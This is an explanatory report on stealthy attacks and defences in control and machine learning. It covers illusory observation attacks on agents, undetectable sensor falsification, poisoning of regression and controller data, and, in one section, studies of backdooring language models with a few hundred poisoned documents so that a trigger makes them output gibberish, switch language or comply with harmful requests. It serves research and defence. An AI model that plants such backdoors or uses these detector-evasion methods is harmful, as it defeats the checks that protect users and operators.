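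In the perfect attack on a moving system, the attacker picks a false starting position that is exactly as likely as the true one, such as its mirror image. The attacker then simulates how the system would respond to the victim's actions from that position, and shows the victim the simulation instead of the real system. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

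The $\epsilon$-illusory attacker has to learn its strategy by trial and error. Training automatically raises the penalty weight on detectability when the estimated divergence is above the limit and lowers it when the divergence is below, so there is no need to guess a suitable weight in advance.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four standard simulated tasks. They compared them with an older attack trained only to reduce the victim's reward, under the same limit on the size of changes as the $\epsilon$-illusory attack. The perfect attack had no size limit. The table gives the victim's average reward, with the share of runs that the detector flagged in brackets:

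| Task | No attack | Older attack | $\epsilon$-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swing it upright) | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

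The $\epsilon$-illusory attack did at least about two thirds as much harm as the older attack in every task, and the detector almost never flagged it. If an alarm prevented all the harm in a run, the older attack on Hopper would reduce the average reward by only about 76, while the $\epsilon$-illusory attack would reduce it by about 1,200. Shrinking the older attack's changes to a quarter of their size did not help it much, because the detector still flagged 76 to 100% of runs.

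In Hopper, the perfectly stealthy attack did only 16% as much harm as the older attack. But in Pendulum it did more harm than the $\epsilon$-illusory attack, probably because it could make changes of any size. There, the limit on effort seems to have reduced the harm more than the limit on detectability did.

The $\epsilon$-illusory results are weaker evidence about the best possible test than the name suggests. In practice, the training penalised the squared distance between the observation shown and the one the simulator predicted, averaged over the last 50 steps. In these simulators, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, so a defender with an exact copy could spot any departure from the physics. *CIVA* (2026), on attacks against agents that plan from video images, uses a similar penalty in its version of the illusory attack. This penalty measures how far each altered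 image is from a plausible clean one, so the paper's "stealth" term measures effort as distance from a prediction.

The study in which ten people could not tell illusory clips from genuine ones has a similar limitation. The participants judged 34% of the genuine clips to be false, so they were not very good at recognising normal behaviour. With so few people and such short clips, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of clip look the same.

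### Learned attacks on vehicles

A real attacker may have no simulator of the target. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trained a neural network to falsify a sensor using only recordings of normal operation. In a simulated electric car, the network falsified the sensor that measures sideways position in the lane. The car strayed up to 2.51 metres and was outside its lane for 3.37 seconds. A detector that checks the size of prediction errors raised alarms on 0.7% of readings, slightly fewer than without an attack.

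The attacking network had to be trained for both harm and stealth. When trained only for harm, it set off the alarm on 76% of readings, and when trained only for stealth, it moved the car no more than its normal tracking error. Training for both produced a deviation of 2.07 metres, which rose to 2.51 metres when the network was also trained to make its false readings resemble recorded ones.

In a second test, they ran the attack in real time on vehicle electronics connected to a simulated truck, and the truck's speed differed from normal by up to 7.7 km/h. They did not attack a real vehicle.

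The evidence for harm in these simulations is stronger than the evidence for stealth. According to ud din and colleagues, the attack evaded five intrusion detectors, but this is convincing for only two, which monitored just the falsified sensor and flagged 0.1% of samples. The other three compared several sensors and flagged 23 to 28%, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. A detector that misses three quarters of the samples can still catch an attack that lasts for thousands of them. If the samples were independent, a defender who accepted one false alarm per million could detect a jump in the share flagged from 1% to 25% after about two dozen samples.

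### Errors that build up, and readings that look too clean

The car attack works because a car's sideways position doesn't correct itself. A general version of this was proved for linear systems by ud din and colleagues. Suppose an attacker can add 0.1 degrees an hour to a room's temperature without being noticed. In an insulated room, this adds up to 2.4 degrees in a day. In a room that loses half of its excess heat every hour, the error never goes above 0.2 degrees. The defender gets about the same evidence each hour in both rooms, but the harm is very different. Russo and Proutiere's attacker uses the same effect by weakening the corrections, so that errors that would normally die out build up.

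Attacks that train against a detector can also make the data look *more* normal than genuine data, which could help a defender. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged about 3% of genuine runs, so about 30 false alarms would be usual in 1,000 runs, but it flagged none of the 1,000 runs under the $\epsilon$-illusory attack. In the car example, the average of the detector's statistic fell from 3.01 to 2.21 during the attack.

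A detector that reacts only to unusually large errors will miss an attack that shrinks them, but a likelihood-ratio test would catch it because unusually small errors are also evidence of an attack. If the car's prediction errors still followed a bell curve and had only shrunk by that proportion, the divergence would be about 0.065 per reading. At a thousand readings a second, the total would reach 6.5 in a tenth of a second, which is enough to make both false alarms and missed detections rare. A perfect illusory attack would not have this weakness, because it triggers alarms as often as normal operation does.

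### How much the attacker has to know

These attacks all depend on detailed knowledge of the system or on extensive access to it:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Hu | the system and its sensor readings | the exact dynamics, the noise levels and the controller's objective |
| Russo and Proutiere | the controller's instructions | the system's transition probabilities and the controller's policy, or enough trials to learn an attack |
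| *Illusory Attacks* | the victim's observations | the true state, an accurate simulator and access to the victim's policy |
| ud din and colleagues | one sensor | long recordings from the same operating conditions and the ability to replace readings |

Errors in this knowledge also build up over time. Suppose the attacker with the hidden heater adds 0.1 degrees an hour and believes the room is insulated, when it actually loses 2% of its excess heat every hour. After a day the attacker has lowered the thermometer reading by 2.4 degrees, but the room is only about 1.9 degrees warmer. Unless the controller has already reacted, the reading is about half a degree too low. The mismatch would be much smaller after a short attack.

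In the main results, the victim also never learns from being attacked. Zhou and Hu tried one exception, in which the controller finds out after each round exactly what the attacker did and allows for it in the next, and the attacker then calculates a new attack. The controller's adjustments recovered some of its losses, but the attacker responded with larger attacks each round, and the controller's cost kept rising. Zhou and Hu suggest that such a contest may never settle down, and leave the analysis to future work.

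## How does the trade-off work for poisoned training data?

Poisoned training data do no harm until somebody trains a model on them and puts it to use. If a defender notices the poisoning before then and throws the data away, the attacker gains nothing. Tampering with a running machine, by contrast, does harm from the start, so it may be worthwhile for the attacker even if it is eventually detected.

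Suppose one set of false records would cost a lender 10 million dollars in bad loans, but the lender has a 90% chance of noticing it. A subtler set would cost 4 million, with a 10% chance. The expected harm is 1 million dollars for the first set and 3.6 million for the second. (A learner that updates while in use gives its defender less time, which helps the online attackers who re-plan after every item.)

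### Harm and risk in one objective

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack around this difference. They study regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, from a list of features. The attacker chooses false records $D_p$ to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\; \alpha\, L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

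Here $L$ is half the mean squared error, $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the honest training data, $w^*$ is the trained model and $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of honest records on which the attacker measures the damage. This is Mei and Zhu's two-level problem with a risk of detection $R$ in place of the effort term. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection, and a lower $\alpha$ describes a more cautious attacker. Effort enters only as a limit on the number of false records the attacker can supply.

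The attacker doesn't know which defence the learner uses. Most defences in this field reject records that lie far from the fitted line or have an unusual influence on it, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base the risk on distance. They take the line fitted to honest data and shift it up and down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the honest errors. The risk is the false records' error from the upper line multiplied by their error from the lower one. For a single record at a distance of $e\sigma$ from the original line, this gives

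$$R = \tfrac14\,\sigma^4\,(e^2-1)^2.$$

The risk is $0.25\sigma^4$ for a record on the line, zero for a record one standard deviation away from it, $2.25\sigma^4$ at two and $16\sigma^4$ at three. This gives the attacker a reason to place records at the edge of the ordinary scatter, where they still pull on the line but do not stand out.

This formula gives only a rough estimate of detectability. A batch of records that all lie exactly one standard deviation above the line has zero risk under the formula, but a defender who plotted the errors might well notice the cluster, because errors in genuine data fall on both sides of the line and at many distances.

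The weight $\alpha$ is hard to interpret unless harm and risk have comparable scales. Harm is a squared error, while risk is a product of two squared errors. If the lender recorded amounts in cents instead of dollars, harm would grow by a factor of 10,000 and risk by a factor of 100 million, so the same $\alpha$ would describe a far more cautious attacker. In a synthetic example without any correction for scale, the false records jumped from far outside the honest data at $\alpha = 1$ to well inside it at $\alpha = 0.6$.

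Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by its largest value in an attack with $\alpha = 1$, and the harm by the model's error after the previous batch of false records. With this correction, the false records moved inward gradually as $\alpha$ fell. The divisor for harm is a heuristic, because the largest possible harm is hard to calculate in advance. As a result, a weight of 0.3 represents only roughly the same degree of caution on two data sets.

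Finding the best possible false records is computationally intractable, so the attacker improves them in batches, calculating how a small change to each record would affect the objective after a short simulated training run.

### When a defence is worse than none

The experiments used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, with 253 to 9,868 training records. The share of false records ranged from zero to 45%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits a model to the records with the smallest errors, Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes records with an unusual influence on training.

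Without a defence, attackers who ignored detection did the most damage. Even against these attackers, some defences reduced the model's error only when less than about 15% of the records were false, and increased it when more were. Against the most cautious attackers ($\alpha = 0.1$), most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Results were similar for small neural networks, though on the loan data the defences worked less well than they did for linear regression.

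A simple average shows how a defence can backfire. Suppose a shop has six honest ratings of −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0, and an attacker adds three ratings of 1.5. The average of all nine is 0.5. The shop knows that three ratings are false but not which ones, so it follows TRIM's procedure and keeps the six closest to the average. These are 0, 0, 1 and the three false ratings, which average 0.92, and repeating the step selects the same six. The defence nearly doubles the error because it discards three honest ratings and keeps all the false ones.

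In a synthetic regression example, TRIM also began to miss false records once these made up about 24% of the data, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the exact number of false records.

Part of the defences' poor performance in the main experiments comes from the set-up. Several of the defences reject a fixed share of the records, which the researchers set in advance at 40%. When only 10% of the records are false, such a defence discards at least a third of the honest ones. A defender with a better estimate would discard fewer. The experiments also measure only how well a defence removes individual records. They don't measure how likely a defender is to notice the false records, and they leave out the event that motivates the attack, in which a defender becomes suspicious and discards everything.

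### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that does not need to know the number of false records. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range for each prediction as well as a best guess. For a record with features $x$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^\top \Sigma\, x.$$

The first term is the scatter of the data around the line, and the second is the uncertainty about the line. BayesClean rejects records that lie too many multiples of $\sigma_*$ from their predicted values. It estimates the scatter from the same data it is checking, so false records that disagree with the honest ones widen the range it accepts.

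By design, a person would inspect the records between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations from their predictions, but in the experiments BayesClean rejected these too. If honest errors follow a bell curve, a band of half a standard deviation on each side keeps only 38% of honest records. (The printed rule compares absolute values, so in practice it may keep more.)

For linear regression, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences when few records were false, and better than most of them once the share of false records passed 20 to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. Neural networks were harder to protect.

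A defence called DUTI also did well. It uses a small set of records that the defender knows have not been poisoned, about 3% as large as the training set. It did poorly on the Boston house price data, where it had only eight such records.

### Many small changes

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically falsify even 20 or 30% of a data set when the data come from sensors. A factory usually buys its sensors from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor can compromise many others with almost no extra effort. The attacker can then make small changes to many readings instead of large changes to a few.

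Suppose a model learns the average of 1,000 independent readings, whose noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker wants to raise that average by 0.1. The changes have to add up to 100:

| Readings altered | Change to each | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |

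The number of altered readings rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the sum of the changes stays the same and the sum of their squares falls a hundredfold. An attacker who measures effort by the number of altered readings would choose the attack in the first row, which is the easiest to detect.

The last attack may also be risky if the defender knows the honest average, because at a divergence of 5 the best test's two error probabilities sum to only about 0.11. A defender who collected the readings to find that average can't run this test, because they have nothing to compare the readings with.

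### How many documents does it take to poison a language model?

Poisoning a large language model can take surprisingly little effort, measured by the number of poisoned documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so 0.1% of its training text would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length they used.

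In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, the smallest with 600 million parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour (here, writing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

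In a second set of experiments, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1 to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them in total when many arrived in the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate update steps on poisoned data. If so, the learner's dynamics matter more here than the share of poisoned data.

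In the sensor example, every uncorrupted reading moves the average back toward the true value. Clean text probably does less to undo a backdoor, because it does not contain the trigger. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the difference. Further training on clean text alone did weaken the backdoor, but slowly.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

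Souly and colleagues measured stealth only in the finished model and did not test whether a defender could find the poisoned documents. In the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, the models behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a similar phrase. In the gibberish experiments, each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter for improbable text would probably catch these documents. The attacker also has to commit to the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. However, filtering may not always be enough, because Souly and colleagues cite another attack that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the training data.

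Getting documents into the training data may not be difficult. By one estimate, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be 0.27% of a typical training set. This is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, estimates that poisoning 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or some 40,000 images, would cost about 60 dollars.

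Later critics have questioned the scope of the result more than the number of documents. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model in the study was much smaller than leading models. It also argues that teaching a model to write gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could make it leak private data.

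Souly and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors survive safety training and whether complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines both questions in models of up to 4 billion parameters. It tracks the backdoors through three later stages of training, but its tests with the fewest poisoned documents use only one training run per setting.

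The share of poisoned data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as $\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. They proved that if the training objective depends smoothly on $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, $a$ should normally be 2, so reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000.

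The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. To explain this, they solved a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one choice of how rare these examples are, the exponent is 0.6, so a hundredth of the poison still does about a sixteenth of the damage.

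### Recordings that look normal

Attackers can also poison the recordings that engineers use to design controllers. The attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* requires no knowledge of the machine. It replaces the recording with one that a different machine could have produced.

Suppose the temperature of an insulated room differs from its target by $x_t$, and the true rule is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. The false recording fits $x_{t+1} = -x_t + u_t$ instead. A controller that works in the false room multiplies the deviation there by a number between −1 and 1 each hour. In the real room, the same controller's multiplier is 2 higher, between 1 and 3, so every deviation grows. If this kind of attack shifted the multiplier by less than 2, some controllers would still work in both rooms.

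The false recording is perfectly consistent, but anyone who knows how rooms behave would find it absurd. It implies that, with the heater off, a room that is one degree too warm will be one degree too cold an hour later. In the paper's simulation, the changes to the data also grew exponentially.

Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, instead designed an attack for a specific detector. The engineer has a set of plausible models $(A, B)$ and calculates the anomaly score

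$$S = \inf_{(A,B)\ \text{plausible}} \;\sum_t \,(x_{t+1}-Ax_t-Bu_t)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_{t+1}-Ax_t-Bu_t),$$

where $\Sigma$ now describes the normal noise. The score is the smallest total prediction error that any plausible model can achieve, and the engineer rejects the data if it exceeds a threshold.

The attacker can multiply each reading by a matrix and add a constant, and can vary both over time. Tsuboi and colleagues proved which of these changes leave the score the same for all possible data. The constant must be zero, and the matrix must stay the same over time. The matrix must also preserve distances measured relative to the noise, as a rotation or reflection does, and turn every plausible model into another plausible one.

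For a room with one thermometer, the only such attack is to reverse the sign of every recorded deviation. When the heater warms the room by a degree, the recording shows it cooling by a degree. The altered data fit $x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t$ exactly as well as the unaltered data fit $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, so the score does not change. An engineer who wants to halve each deviation would choose $u_t = 0.5x_t$ instead of $u_t = -0.5x_t$, and the real deviations would grow by half every hour.

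This works only because the theorem assumes the engineer knows nothing about how the inputs affect the machine. An engineer who knows that a heater raises the temperature would reject the false model immediately.

With several sensors, the attacker can search among many rotations for the most harmful one. Tsuboi and colleagues did this for a simulated suspension system with four state variables. They compared it with random noise and with an older attack that only limits the size of the changes. In the table, a growth factor above 1 means that the finished controller makes the system unstable:

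| Attack | Growth factor per step | Anomaly score | Total size of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Score-preserving | 2.67 | practically 0 | 23.2 |
| Older attack, small limit | 1.14 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Older attack, large limit | 1.23 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Random noise | 0.95 | 60,200 | 16.4 |

The older attack destabilised the system with changes about a sixteenth as large, but the anomaly score exposed it. The honest data in this test contained no noise, which makes tampering easier to see. With noise at the level the detector expects, honest data would score about 36, so a score of 3,010 would still stand out.

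Other detectors might notice large changes, so Tsuboi and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the changes. At a size of 15.6 the growth factor was 1.66. At 9.0 it was 0.99, and the attack no longer destabilised the system. An attacker who can make only small changes therefore does more harm with the visible attack.

The attacker must control every sensor reading and know the true dynamics, the engineer's design method, the set of plausible models and the noise level. The attacker can choose the matrix before the recording begins, knowing that the score will not change but not how much harm the matrix will do on new data.

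### What the data alone cannot prove

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that no detector, however good, can certify a recording as genuine from the recording alone. They consider a noise-free linear system with unknown dynamics and several sensors. Some sensor records are in protected storage, and the attacker can change the others at will.

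Suppose one vehicle has a protected position sensor and an unprotected speed sensor. In a second vehicle, the unprotected sensor reports speed plus position. If an attacker subtracts the position from that sensor's records, the second vehicle's recording can be identical to the first vehicle's honest one. A detector that accepts the honest recording must then accept the poisoned one too.

Extra sensors don't remove the difficulty, even if the engineer knows that the attacker altered only one of them. An engineer who knew what each sensor measures could check them against each other, but here the engineer has to learn this from data that includes the altered readings. Shinohara and colleagues also showed that ignoring the unprotected records gives the engineer as good a worst-case guarantee as any other approach. The engineer can't guarantee that anything described only by those records will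 stay within a safety limit.

The proof rules out certainty, but a detector can still provide useful evidence. An engineer who thinks a sensor is unlikely to report speed plus position has some reason to trust the recording. Many attackers will also lack the knowledge to produce a perfectly consistent forgery.

### What trusted data change

In the room with the reversed records, one genuine reading after an hour of heating would expose the attack. Shinohara and colleagues use trusted data in a similar way. They assume the attacker altered only the stored recording and that the readings are genuine once the controller is running.

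The controller starts with only the protected records and adds small random changes to its inputs. It gradually learns from the live readings how the unprotected sensor's output depends on the inputs and the other sensors. Once the inputs have varied enough, it can reconstruct what the stored records should have contained. Any difference between the reconstruction and the stored records is due to the attacker, and the controller then uses the repaired data.

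One test used a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, with an attacker who subtracted the cart's position from its recorded speed. A standard data-driven controller became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that did not use the speed records followed its target well but exceeded the speed limit. A new controller that repairs the data exceeded the limit slightly at first, then stayed within it after the repair.

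The method works only if the protected sensors are enough to determine the system's whole state. Noise makes the reconstruction inexact, and Shinohara and colleagues leave that case for future work. They also leave open how to handle an attacker who can alter the live readings as well, since the controller would then have no trusted data for checking the unprotected records.

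## How can a defender use the same cost structure?

Repairing records with trusted data undoes an attack that has already happened. A defender can also act earlier and change the attacker's control problem, so that the same harm takes more effort or carries a greater risk of detection.

### Making the learner harder to steer

In a single line of the 2018 paper, Zhu suggests that a generic defence may be to limit the attacker's control over the learner. The simplest way to do this is to lower the learning rate. In the two-step example, the shop's score moved halfway towards each day's rating. Suppose it moves only a quarter of the way:

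$$w_{t+1} = 0.75\,w_t + 0.25\,y_t.$$

After two days the score is $0.1875\,y_0 + 0.25\,y_1$. To bring it to 1, an attacker now has to send ratings of 1.92 and 2.56, which raises the effort from 3.2 to 10.24. The attack also becomes easier to detect. If honest ratings have a variance of 1, the KL divergence rises from 1.6 to 5.12, and the sum of the best test's two error probabilities falls from 0.37 to 0.11.

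But the score also follows changes in honest ratings more slowly. If the product improves and honest ratings rise to an average of 1, the score reaches only 0.44 after two days, compared with 0.75 at the old learning rate. It takes about eight days to get 90% of the way to the new average, instead of four.

The lower rate hinders a patient attacker less. With unlimited time, the least effort that brings the score to 1 on a chosen day is $(2-\eta)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is 3 at the old rate and 7 at the new one, so the effort rises by a factor of 2.3 rather than 3.2. The learning rate does not change the final effect of an attack that never stops, because the score eventually settles around the average of the ratings it receives. The earlier limit of 0.05, for an attacker who submits 1% of the ratings and cannot give a rating above 5, is therefore the same for every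 learning rate.

To lower the limit, the shop has to restrict the ratings themselves, either with a tighter cap or by limiting how many ratings one group of users can supply. Halving either the cap or the attacker's share halves the limit. A cap doesn't help the learner distinguish an attack from honest change, though. If an attacker sends a rating of 1 every day, the score moves just as it would if the product had really improved. Other ways of making a learner less responsive also have drawbacks when nobody attacks. Corruption-tolerant bandits give up some reward, and BayesClean discards honest records.

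### Training on attacks

To resist test-time attacks, a defender wants every picture within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training picture to get the correct label. This amounts to infinitely many conditions, which are fairly easy to enforce for a linear classifier but impractical for a deep network. *Adversarial training* approximates them with a finite number. The defender attacks the current model, adds the altered picture to the training data with its correct label, updates the model, and repeats.

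Zhu points out that this resembles data poisoning, because the defender also uses data to move the model where they want it. In the control problem, the state is the model, the input is the next training item and the dynamics are one update. The running cost can be 1 per item, and the terminal cost penalises a final model whose boundary passes too close to the training data. The added items don't have to be attacks, but Zhu suggests limiting the defender to pictures that an attacker has produced against the current model, whether or not they fooled it.

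The usual mathematical form of adversarial training is a *min-max* problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The attacker chooses the worst change $\delta_i$ to each picture, and the defender chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that make the resulting loss as small as possible. For a linear classifier, which gives each pixel value a weight, the worst change has a formula. If each value can change by up to $\epsilon$, the worst change lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a deep network, the trainer has to search for the worst change before every update, which usually takes several passes through the network.

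Control theory offered a shortcut by treating each layer of the network as one time step. The change to the picture then enters only at the first step, so the trainer can calculate the costate there once and use it to improve the change several times before making another full pass through the network. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) gave the first convergence analysis of an algorithm of this kind. Under its assumptions, a nearly worst-case attack gives a nearly correct update, so the inner search does not have to be exact.

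Robust training still protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. In the 2025 SCOOTER experiment, strong recolouring nearly always fooled a classifier trained to resist small changes. Robust training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, so Redgrave and Czajka's 2025 method aims to improve accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train them on harmful requests and safe answers. *TRACE* (2026), on attacks spread over several messages, describes the training data of two such defences. STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety, uses 50,000 examples, none of them multi-turn conversations. Red-Queen-Guard uses 11,200 multi-turn conversations.

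A defender can also correct the model while it is processing an input. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a feedback controller that adjusts the model's internal state from layer to layer. It compares the task to a journey, with a terminal cost for missing the destination and a running cost for straying from the planned route. The table gives accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words with similar ones:

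| Model and text | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, unaltered text | 87.2% | 86.1% |
| DistilBERT, TextFooler attack | 24.7% | 41.7% |
| RoBERTa, unaltered text | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa, TextFooler attack | 27.0% | 37.4% |

These models are small by current standards, but the figures can be used to judge when a defence is worthwhile. If all errors matter equally, the controller is worthwhile for DistilBERT once about 6.5% of the texts are attacks of this sort, and for RoBERTa once about 2% are. Even with the controller, both models get most of the attacked texts wrong.

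### Planning for a stealthy attacker

The controllers in earlier sections did not prepare for an attack. Patil and colleagues also study a controller that does. The controller chooses inputs $u_t$ and the attacker adds a bias $\theta_t$ to the natural noise. With $c$ as the controller's running cost, they solve

$$\min_u \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\int_0^T \Big( c(x_t,u_t) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta_t\|^2 \Big)\,dt.$$

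The last term is the same penalty on detectability as before, so a larger $\lambda$ describes a more cautious attacker.

This game is equivalent to a problem with no attacker in it. For any cost $C$ that depends on chance,

$$\max_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[C] - \lambda D(P\|Q)\big\} = \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{C/\lambda}\big].$$

The left side is the stealthy attacker's problem. The right side uses only the normal distribution $Q$ and is the objective of *risk-sensitive control*, which gives rare large losses more weight than a plain average does. Suppose the cost is 0 on 80% of days and 10 on the others, for an average of 2. With $\lambda = 5$, the right side is 4.1. The attacker reaches the same figure by raising the share of bad days to 65%. The average cost is then 6.5, and subtracting the detectability penalty of 2.4 leaves 4.1. A controller designed for this attacker therefore behaves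 like a risk-sensitive controller designed for no attacker. As $\lambda$ grows, the risk-sensitive objective approaches the ordinary average.

The game is also a form of *H-infinity control*, which limits how strongly any disturbance can affect a system. Take the insulated room, let $x$ be the deviation from the target temperature, and let the running cost be $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$. Heating, attack and noise all add to the temperature, and the noise has a variance of 1 per hour. The solution for a long run is

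$$u = -\frac{x}{\sqrt{1-1/\lambda}}, \qquad \theta = \frac{x}{\lambda\sqrt{1-1/\lambda}}.$$

| $\lambda$ the controller plans for | Hourly correction per degree | Attacker's hourly push per degree | Average cost without an attack | Average cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attacker | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | n/a |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 1.25 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.67 | 3.35 |

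If the room starts on target and there is no noise, the controller guarantees that the total of $x^2+u^2$ is at most $\lambda$ times the total of the attacker's squared pushes. So $\lambda$, which describes the attacker's caution, also limits the harm per unit of squared effort. No controller can reduce this limit to 1.

With the ordinary controller in the first row, an attacker with a weight below 2 can make the deviations grow without limit. The controller in the last row withstands any attacker with a weight above 1.2, but its cost is 34% higher when nobody attacks.

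Patil and colleagues study nonlinear systems, for which no such formula exists. Their controller simulates 10,000 random futures in which neither side acts, and gives the most weight to those with a low cost. It then steers in the direction the noise pushed at the start of those futures. The same simulations also give the attacker's best push, which is in the opposite direction. The method needs a simulator and works only if the controller can act with little effort wherever the noise is strong, because the attacker uses the same channels as the noise.

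They tested it on a simulated unicycle that had to reach a target without entering an unsafe region, while the attacker altered its acceleration and turning. Without an attack, the unicycle entered the region in none of 100 runs. When it used an ordinary controller that the attacker knew, it entered the region in some runs, and in more of them when $\lambda$ was lower. The controller that planned for the attack with $\lambda = 0.1$ kept it out of the region.

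In the second test, a simulated car had to stay on a road until the finish line. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a longer account of the same work, reports a crash rate of about 35% under attack at $\lambda = 1.5$, and about zero with the new controller. With 100 runs shown, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no crashes. Both tests also favour the defender, because the controller plans with the attacker's exact $\lambda$.

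### Paying for detection where it deters

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study how a defender with a limited budget should place sensors along the links of a network when an attacker chooses routes through it to valuable targets. The defender must also keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a limit. The best sensors in the paper's tests each give a false alarm 0.55% of the time, but with ten of them the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 5.4%.

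The attacker gains $G$ from an attack that goes undetected and loses $L$ from one that does not. If the detection probability is $p$, the expected payoff is $(1-p)G - pL$, so the attack is worthwhile only if

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a building has a vault and a storeroom. A thief gains 3 from the vault or 1 from the storeroom, and loses 1 if detected at either. The vault therefore needs a detection probability above 75% to deter the thief, and the storeroom needs one above 50%. The owner can afford a total of 130 percentage points:

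| Detection at the vault | Detection at the storeroom | Thief's expected payoff, vault | Thief's expected payoff, storeroom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0.40 | −0.30 | attacks the vault |
| 100% | 30% | −1.00 | 0.40 | attacks the storeroom |
| 78% | 52% | −0.12 | −0.04 | stays away |

Splitting the budget equally fails, and so does making the vault completely secure. Raising detection at the vault from 65% to 74% would catch more thieves but deter none, while raising it to 76% would change the thief's decision.

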